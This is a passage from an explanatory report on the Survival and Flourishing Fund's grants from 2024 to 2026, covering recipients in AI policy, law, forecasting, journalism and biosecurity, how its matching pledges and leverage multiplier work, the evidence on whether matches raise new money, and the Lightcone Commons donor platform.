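- The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, got $183,000.
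- The Effective Institutions Project, which tries to improve how powerful institutions make decisions, was recommended $145,000 and kept a Speculation Grant of $210,000. Its total for 2026 is about $2.2 million.
- Convergence Analysis got $67,000 for its AI Clarity programme.
- Psychosecurity Ethics, which is concerned with AI's power to manipulate people, got $38,000.

The Main Track recommended $154,000 for the philosopher Nick Bostrom's Macrostrategy Research Initiative, which kept a slightly larger Speculation Grant.

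Two recipients worked mainly on relations with China. The Safe AI Forum runs the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where senior Chinese and Western scientists discuss the dangers of AI. It got $580,000 from the round, and the Initiative Committee gave $500,000 for the dialogues in the same year. The Oxford China Policy Lab, which studies Chinese technology policy, got $219,000 and was one of the few recipients that both the Main and Fairness Tracks supported substantially. The Safe AI Forum got nothing more through SFF's rounds, but the Oxford lab got about $1.6 million in 2026.

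### Law

No legal group received money from both the Main Track and the Fairness Track. The legal groups funded through the Main Track were concerned with catastrophic risk. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which uses lawsuits to make developers of dangerous technology more careful, received $266,000 of its $278,000 from that track. The Main Track also provided most of the $134,000 for the Center for Law and AI Risk, which supports legal scholars, and all of the $29,000 for the Legal Safety Lab.

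The Fairness Track chose JUSTICE, which works across the British justice system, and gave $5,000 to Foxglove, which takes technology companies and governments to court. Both groups deal with harms people already face.

By 2026 SFF was giving much more to the groups the Main Track had chosen. Its funding had risen to about $1 million for Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and to $771,000 for the Legal Safety Lab.

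### Scenarios and forecasts

The AI Futures Project writes detailed accounts of how AI might develop. It received $505,000, of which $352,000 came from the Freedom Track, $82,000 from the simulated average and $71,000 from the Main Track.

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research and soon far exceeds human ability. The story has two endings, one in which developers race ahead and one in which they slow down. US Vice President JD Vance read it, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026). Thomas Larsen, the first head of the Center for AI Policy, co-wrote *AI 2027*.

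Scott Alexander, another co-author, had been a Main Track Recommender in the round that funded the project. SFF has not said whether Alexander declared a conflict. The Main Track's contribution was small, so there is little sign that the connection helped.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) later checked their scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised this to about 75% in July 2026 as more data came in. Most of the qualitative predictions, however, were on schedule. The year in the scenario's title was the authors' single most likely date for human-level AI, but their median dates were somewhat later.

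Their forecasts changed a good deal in 2026. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought forward Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. The forecasts barely changed in August, but in November Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made a much larger revision in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as AI good enough that a company would rather use it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, even the most aggressive forecaster among them had put only a 50% chance on this happening before 2029.

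The biggest reason for the revision was an estimate by METR, another recipient of the 2024 round. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI had caused around 80% of the acceleration. The AI Futures Project's model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%, even on its most aggressive settings. But METR's range ran from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and a true figure near the low end would remove much of the case for so sharp a revision. Some of the team's simpler extrapolations, which do not rely on METR's figure in the same way, also gave dates between late 2027 and mid-2028.

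The project has also moved from prediction towards advocacy. In 2026 it published a second scenario, in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* announcement calls this scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction". The November forecast came with a call to pause or slow the development of the most advanced AI. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander praised the team's foresight and credited *AI 2027* with predicting the rise of coding agents in early 2026, though he co-wrote that scenario.

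In 2024 SFF recommended $9,000 for Technology Strategy Roleplay, which runs role-playing games about the future of AI, and the organization kept a Speculation Grant of $49,256. In 2026 SFF recommended $523,000 for it.

### Journalism

The Tarbell Fellowship trains people to report on AI. Fellows now study for three months and then work at a news organisation for nine, according to the Tarbell Center's *Fellowship* page. The Main Track gave $507,000 of the fellowship's $520,000, and the Freedom and Fairness Tracks gave $7,000 between them. A year later, Mowshowitz wrote in a review reproduced on Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* page that it was hard to say whether AI reporting needed more investment or whether reporters needed fellowships, but he still thought the program unusual enough to deserve more money.

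The Tarbell fellowship drew criticism in late 2025. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* named SFF among the donors and argued that the donors were paying for stories that amplified their own fears. Its main evidence was that fellows often wrote about AI safety and regulation. OpenAI complained privately to NBC News after a Tarbell fellow there reported on the company's legal threats against non-profit critics. One of those critics, the Future of Life Institute, was also a Tarbell donor. NBC then added a disclosure to the article.

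Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, replied that neither donors nor Tarbell had any say over what fellows wrote, and that OpenAI was attacking the reporter's funding instead of answering the findings. People at several host newsrooms told Tani that fellows worked under the newsrooms' own editors. Tani credited the fellows with scoops, some positive about AI or critical of Anthropic, but thought editors should hesitate to host reporters paid by an organisation with a point of view.

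Editorial independence is only a partial answer to the objection, because donors can also change what the public reads by paying for more reporters on one subject. The Examiner did not show that this had happened. Its list of suspect topics included deepfakes, cheating and the energy use of data centres, which many reporters without such funding also cover, and it did not compare the funded reporters' coverage with theirs. The NBC case is more damaging because readers learned of the connection only after the subject of the story complained.

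In October 2026, *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) reported that the Tarbell Center was about to fund newsrooms directly, with $10 million to spend by the end of 2027. *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (Roush, 2026) listed the first two grants: $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, a show by the technology journalists Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, and $250,000 for an NPR team that covers power and influence. Until then, Tarbell had awarded about $400,000 over four years, in grants of at most $20,000, according to *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). The priorities for the new money include investigations of leading AI companies and their lobbying, subjects on which Tarbell's donors are not neutral. Tarbell names everyone who gives it more than $10,000 and asks newsrooms to disclose its support.

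By Manifund's count, Tallinn provided 8% of the about $26 million in grants made to Tarbell since 2022, and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) provided 89%.

### Work outside AI

The Freedom Track supplied nearly two-thirds of the $1.6 million for the twelve recipients outside AI, and the Fairness Track nothing.

| Recipient | Main source in 2024 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
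| Global Shield | Freedom | $424,000 | none | none |
| SecureBio | Main | $254,000 | $754,000 | $927,000 |
| MSEP Project | Freedom | $166,000 | none | none |
| Sentinel | Main | $131,000 | none | none |
| SecureDNA | Main | $128,000 | $1,500,000 | $692,000 |
| Charter Cities Institute | Freedom | $119,000 | none | none |
| Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) | Freedom | $113,000 | $30,000 | $673,000 |
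| Blueprint Biosecurity | Freedom | $78,000 | none | none |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute | Freedom | $53,000 | none | none |
| Palladium Magazine | Freedom | $42,000 | none | none |
| Balsa Policy Institute | Freedom | $33,000 | none | none |
| History Lab | Simulated average | $27,000 | none | none |

Biosecurity groups received $460,000. SecureBio works on detecting new pandemics early, and Blueprint Biosecurity works on protective equipment and cleaner indoor air. SecureDNA provides software that lets companies selling synthetic DNA check whether an order includes part of a dangerous pathogen. SFF's recommendation for SecureDNA rose almost twelvefold in 2025, while the whole round less than doubled. The Main Track's Recommenders, a largely new group, accounted for $1,423,000 of SecureDNA's 2025 total.

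SFF has not explained the increase. Biosecurity overlaps with AI safety because AI could help people design or make pathogens, and screening DNA orders at the point of sale works regardless of how the customer got the design. The Center for AI Policy had lobbied for this screening and was the only listed endorser of a 2024 bill on it.

Another $721,000 went to groups concerned with global catastrophes of any kind. Global Shield lobbies governments to prepare for them. It got $353,000 of its $424,000 from the Freedom Track. Sentinel's forecasters watch the news for early signs of catastrophe. ALLFED studies how to feed people after a disaster that ruins harvests, such as a nuclear war. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute is a research group.

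The remaining grants had little in common. The MSEP Project makes software for designing molecular machines, and History Lab at Columbia University analyses declassified government documents. Palladium, a magazine about politics and society, kept a $100,000 Speculation Grant. Mowshowitz founded the Balsa Policy Institute, a think tank on US policy, and served on the panel that funded it. Under SFF's usual conflict rules, the other two Freedom Track Recommenders would have made that decision.

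The Charter Cities Institute promotes new cities with their own laws and regulations, mostly in poor countries. Its whole grant came from the Freedom Track, whose interests include self-governing territories. It is the only grant in the round with a public disendorsement. The Survival and Flourishing Fund marks it with two asterisks, one for each objector, but does not give their names or reasons. Disendorsing is optional, so the other 79 grants may also have had objectors.

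In 2025 two Recommenders disendorsed a $667,000 recommendation for Ovelle Bio, a company trying to grow human eggs from stem cells, and one disendorsed a $30,000 recommendation for Zig Zag Technology, but both recommendations stood. The Charter Cities Institute has received no further SFF grants, but Tallinn still seems interested in charter cities. SFF's 2026 list includes $250,000 for Pronomos Capital, which invests in such cities, to pay for education and advocacy about self-governing jurisdictions and to look for charitable projects inside them.

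## Bringing in other donors: from the 2024 list to matching pledges

In the 2024 round, SFF published a list of where its Recommenders would have sent more money, but it gave other donors no incentive to follow the list. The round included no Matching Pledges, which SFF introduced in 2025. These are commitments by a Funder to add money in proportion to what a recipient raises from outside donors. Any match a 2024 recipient advertised in autumn 2024 came from a separate arrangement.

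### The 2024 list

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024) describes two simulations, with $5 million and $10 million more to allocate. The software divided the extra money among the Recommenders in proportions based on Tallinn's valuations of them, then allocated it in the usual way. SFF listed a result only if it was at least $100,000 or at least 10% of the applicant's base request.

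| Organisation | Recommended in 2024 | Extra with $5 million more | Extra with $10 million more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | $1,146,000 | $320,000 | $640,000 |
| Palisade Research | $586,000 | $250,000 | $410,000 |
| MATS Research | $639,000 | $220,000 | $440,000 |
| Simon Institute | $364,000 | $190,000 | $450,000 |
| METR | $204,000 | none listed | $120,000 |

The two scenarios are alternatives, so the center's $640,000 includes the $320,000. The listed amounts add up to about $2.9 million in the smaller scenario and $8.1 million in the larger one. The rest would presumably have gone to grants too small to list.

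By the Recommenders' estimates, these extra dollars were worth less than those Tallinn had already given. In the earlier example of X and Y, the next dollar was worth 4, and another $40,000 would lower that to 3. A donor who used the list funded whatever had just missed out and had no influence on what Tallinn gave.

SFF kept publishing the list when it introduced matching pledges. Its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) used scenarios of $5 million and $15 million, and METR would have received another $1,210,000 in the larger one.

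### How a Matching Pledge works

An applicant who wants a match proposes its terms, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process*. There are four things to choose:

- The matching rate is what the Funder adds for each outside dollar, from $0.25 (written 0.25x) to $4 (4x).
- The baseline is the amount the applicant wants as an ordinary grant before any of its money becomes conditional.
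- The target is the amount of outside donations the applicant wants matched.
- The deadline is the end of the year in which SFF announces the pledge, or the end of March, June or September in the following year.

The largest possible pledge is the rate multiplied by the target. In SFF's example, an imaginary Beta Institute has a baseline of $35,000, a rate of 2x and a target of $50,000, so its pledge can be at most $100,000. The first $35,000 it receives from SFF is an ordinary grant, the next $100,000 is a pledge, and anything above $135,000 is an ordinary grant again.

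| Total recommended | Ordinary grant | Matching Pledge |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $20,000 | none |
| $100,000 | $35,000 | $65,000 |
| $250,000 | $150,000 | $100,000 |

To claim the $65,000, the institute would have to raise $32,500. If it already had a $20,000 Speculation Grant, SFF would deduct that from the ordinary grant first, leaving the pledge unchanged.

The recipient must receive the donations between the announcement and the deadline. The donations can come from foundations, companies or individuals, but not directly or indirectly from a Funder of the round. Applicants can also exclude particular donors, such as a regular backer whose gifts would use up the match without widening the applicant's support.

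Recipients claim the money quarterly by sending SFF their donation records. AI Safety Camp, which helps people start out in AI safety research, asked its donors for a receipt and permission for SFF to contact them. Recipients can claim part of a pledge, but each quarterly payment must be at least $10,000. Reaching that minimum takes $10,000 in donations at 1x, $5,000 at 2x and $40,000 at 0.25x. The minimum matters most for small pledges. A recipient with a $20,000 pledge at 1x must raise half that amount in a single quarter to get anything. Pledges are not legally binding.

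### How the algorithm rewards a match

Applicants who ask for a match get more weight in the S-Process. The software first allocates the money as if there were no matching and adds up the value of each applicant's grant on the Recommenders' curves. It then calculates the value of the grant plus the outside dollars needed to claim the pledge, allowing for the share the applicant is likely to claim. The second value divided by the first is the applicant's leverage multiplier. The software multiplies the applicant's curves by this number and allocates all the money again.

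Suppose the value of a dollar to an applicant starts at 1 and falls evenly to 0 at $400,000. The total value of *x* dollars, up to that limit, is

*V*(*x*) = *x* − *x*² / 800,000.

If the applicant receives $100,000 in the first allocation, that amount is worth 87,500. The table shows the multiplier if the whole sum is a pledge and the applicant claims all of it.

| Rate | Outside money needed | Total funding | Value | Multiplier |
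|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25x | $400,000 | $500,000 | 200,000 | 2.3 |
| 1x | $100,000 | $200,000 | 150,000 | 1.7 |
| 4x | $25,000 | $125,000 | 105,469 | 1.2 |

Applicants therefore get more weight for choosing a rate that makes fundraising harder, though with diminishing returns. At 0.25x, the last $100,000 in this example adds nothing, because the applicant has no use for more than $400,000. The multiplier also falls if the applicant is expected to claim only a small part of its pledge. On the simplest reading of SFF's outline, an applicant expected to claim only half of its 1x pledge would have $50,000 from SFF and $50,000 from others. That is worth no more than an ordinary $100,000 grant, so the multiplier would be 1.

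A matching multiplier can greatly increase a grant. In the first allocation, the applicant's funding stopped where the next dollar was worth 0.75. If that cut-off stayed the same, a multiplier of 1.7 would raise the recommendation from $100,000 to $225,000, and a multiplier of 1.2 would raise it to about $151,000. In a real round, the cut-off would move as other applicants competed for the same money, so the gains would usually be smaller. If the applicant had set its target at $100,000 with no baseline, the pledge would stop at $100,000 and the other $125,000 would be an ordinary grant, so asking for a match can also bring in unconditional money.

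Applicants who do not ask for a match keep a multiplier of 1. This puts them at a disadvantage to those who do, even if the Recommenders think just as highly of their work.

### The first pledges

Tallinn was again the only Funder in 2025. SFF had expected to distribute $10-20 million but recommended $34.33 million, of which $9.71 million (28%) was in matching pledges. It listed 29 recipients with pledges, of which 22 had chosen a rate of 1x and only two a higher rate.

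The table shows the seven largest pledges, five of which went to 2024 recipients. The other two went to PIBBSS, which runs research fellowships in AI safety, and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a policy research group.

| Recipient | Pledge in the announcement | Pledge in the full grant list | Rate | Outside money needed for the larger figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $1,392,000 | $1,607,000 | 1x | $1,607,000 |
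| PIBBSS | $994,000 | $994,000 | 1x | $994,000 |
| Palisade Research | $928,000 | $1,123,000 | 1x | $1,123,000 |
| FAR AI | $719,000 | $719,000 | 0.25x | $2,876,000 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | $696,000 | $696,000 | 0.25x | $2,784,000 |
| AI Futures Project | $500,000 | $500,000 | 1x | $500,000 |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $500,000 | $650,000 | 0.25x | $2,600,000 |

Speculation Grants seem to explain why three of the figures differ. The announcement separately lists $0.88 million that SFF had previously awarded as Speculation Grants but would pay out only if the recipients met the matching requirements. The full list includes this money in the pledges. MIRI's gap of $215,000 and Lightcone's of $150,000 exactly match their Speculation Grants. Palisade's gap is $195,000, and its $205,000 Speculation Grant appears to have been split between that amount and a $10,000 ordinary grant.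 The three gaps account for $560,000 of the $0.88 million.

Recipients would have needed about $16 million from other donors to claim every pledge on the full list. Four groups with a rate of 0.25x (the three in the table and the Effective Institutions Project) accounted for $9.7 million of that.

### What recipients raised

The matching pledge to MIRI is the best documented. MIRI (2025) set a target of $6 million for its first fundraiser in six years and told donors that SFF would match the first $1.6 million one for one. By the 31 December deadline, it had raised $1,802,437 and earned the full match, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). The total was about $3.4 million, which was 57% of the target but still made this MIRI's largest fundraiser.

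MIRI had raised $514,853 before Christmas Day and received another $1,287,584 by the end of the year, including $582,427 on the last day. About 350 people gave, and the 195 new donors supplied 38% of the money.

Larger gifts followed. In January an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to complete the fundraiser, and shortly afterwards Moskovitz gave $10 million. Neither gift could have increased SFF's match, because the deadline had passed and MIRI had already reached the limit.

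Lightcone told donors that it would probably shut down if it raised less than $1.4 million. It also advertised a smaller match than SFF's list implies, saying SFF would add 12.5% to the first $2.6 million in donations, or $325,000 at most. The donation page for Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* (2025) shows $1,457,155 raised towards a goal of $2 million. If donors gave nothing by other routes, SFF would add $182,000 at the advertised rate or $364,000 at the listed rate of 0.25x, a little over half of the maximum match in either case.

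Palisade Research had about seven months of funding left in December 2025. In *Help us research catastrophic AI risks and tell the world* (2025), it promised to double every donation up to $1,133,000, its entire SFF recommendation. It is unclear how much of the match Palisade claimed, because SFF's full list shows pledges at their maximum and does not record what recipients earned.

Two smaller campaigns suggest that a match affects how recipients behave. AI Safety Camp still had up to $50,000 of its $110,000 match available when it advertised the March deadline. ALTER Israel (2025), a non-profit that works on AI safety and public health, already had funding for its basic work through most of 2026, but it sought more donations specifically to earn its $22,000 match.

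### Whether matching brings in new money

Tallinn keeps any SFF matching money that recipients fail to claim, so these pledges are less open to the common objection that the large donor would have given the money anyway. But once a recipient is sure to reach its limit, another donation doesn't increase the match. MIRI ended up about $195,000 over its limit, so in hindsight any one donor who gave less than that could have given nothing without reducing MIRI's match. Donors could not have known this on Christmas Eve, when MIRI was more than $1 million short.

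Outside donors might also have given the same amount without a match, and SFF's rules don't exclude such donations. A donation counts even if it was promised before the pledge, as long as the money arrives afterwards, and even if the donor has never heard of the match. Grants from a recipient's usual backers also count unless the recipient has excluded them. The Tarbell Center, for example, had a $200,000 pledge at 1x, and Coefficient Giving had long provided most of its grant money. Unless Tarbell had excluded Coefficient Giving, a single routine grant from it could have earned the whole match.

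Field experiments suggest that matches bring in some new money, but much less than a dollar for each dollar offered. *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?* (2007), by the economists Dean Karlan and John List, reports on letters sent to about 50,000 past donors to an American non-profit. Offering a match raised donations per letter by 19%, not counting the matching money. Offering two or three dollars for each dollar donated worked no better than offering one.

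In *Matched fundraising* (2011), Steffen Huck and Imran Rasul reported a less favourable result from letters sent to people who had attended the Bavarian State Opera. The opera received more in total with a match, but donors themselves gave less than when the letter only announced a large gift from someone else. This suggests that Tallinn could sometimes attract more money from other donors by announcing an unconditional grant.

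Both experiments used letters to ordinary donors, who may respond differently from the foundations and wealthy individuals behind much of the funding for AI safety. But they still cast doubt on SFF's leverage multiplier, which counts all the outside money needed to claim the pledge as a result of it. Suppose the applicant in the earlier example would have raised $84,000 without a match, and the match increases this by 19% to $100,000. With an ordinary grant, it would have $184,000, worth about 141,700 on its curve. With the match, it has $200,000, worth 150,000. The true multiplier is then about 1.06 rather than 1.7, so the applicant gains a large advantage over others for a tiny improvement.

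MIRI's results fit either view. Its first count, in January, came to just over $1.6 million, almost exactly the amount needed for the full match, which suggests that donors were trying to reach that amount. But 31 December is also the end of the US tax year, when many people give anyway, and MIRI had published a widely discussed book a few months before. It had no recent fundraiser to compare this one with.

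Besides raising new money, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) says it wants recipients to depend less on their existing funders and wants to defer "to some extent" to other donors on how much a recipient should get. SFF's loose rules suit the last aim, because a donation from someone who has never heard of the match is better evidence of independent support than one made because of it. This is a good argument for making some grants conditional, but it does not justify a multiplier that treats all the outside money as a result of the pledge. Deferring to donors also favours groups that are good at fundraising, which may not be the ones doing the best work.

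### A second large Funder in 2026

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) reports that it expected to distribute $14-28 million in its 2026 Main Round and ended up with $63.64 million. Nearly all the growth since 2025 came from Moskovitz, the round's second Funder. The entries in SFF's full list add up to about $29.0 million from Moskovitz and $34.1 million from Tallinn, who had provided almost exactly that amount the year before.

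Pledges made up about $9.0 million of Tallinn's 2026 total, across 39 entries. That was 14% of the whole round and 26% of Tallinn's part, close to the share in 2025. The largest pledge, $1,426,000, was to METR. The list includes no pledges from Moskovitz.

In one round, Moskovitz provided far more than the $16 million that outside donors would have had to give to claim every 2025 pledge. It is unclear how much of this was new money for the field, since Moskovitz was already its largest donor and some of these grants may have replaced others. The change also makes new pledges harder to claim, because donations from a Funder do not count and Moskovitz is now a Funder. Read literally, the ban on indirect donations would also cover grants that Coefficient Giving makes with his money.

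Tallinn has also used matching outside the grant rounds. Survival and Flourishing Corp is offering a prize of $5-20 million for getting leading AI companies to inspect one another's security under independent supervision. Tallinn is contributing at least $5 million and will add up to $5 million more, giving one dollar for every two from other funders. If others gave $10 million, the prize would reach its maximum.

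### Lightcone Commons

In 2026, Lightcone Infrastructure launched Lightcone Commons, a separate platform for donors who want to share the cost of grants. It is meant to solve a problem that matching only partly addresses. When donors all like a project, each would prefer someone else to pay for it first, because that leaves more money for their own favourites.

Donors on the platform rank the projects they want to fund, or the evaluators whose advice they want to follow. If several donors want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets for the round. Suppose one donor with a budget of $1 million would fund a project up to $100,000, and another with $3 million would fund it up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 into $25,000 and $75,000, and the second donor pays the remaining $50,000. Donors can see the applications and most of the evaluations before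 committing any money, and they can't veto each other's grants.

The platform uses a version of the S-Process, and Mowshowitz described it as a complement to SFF in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*. It is open to anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year. Donors pay 5% on top of their grants, of which 2% goes to the evaluators whose recommendations they follow. Evaluators therefore earn more when donors give more on their recommendations, but this rewards good judgment only if donors can recognise it.

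Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, expected the first round to distribute $15-25 million. The launch post for Lightcone Commons tentatively listed $10 million from Tallinn, on condition that others contributed $10 million. The other funders listed, including Moskovitz, had provisionally offered about $14 million, enough to meet the condition.
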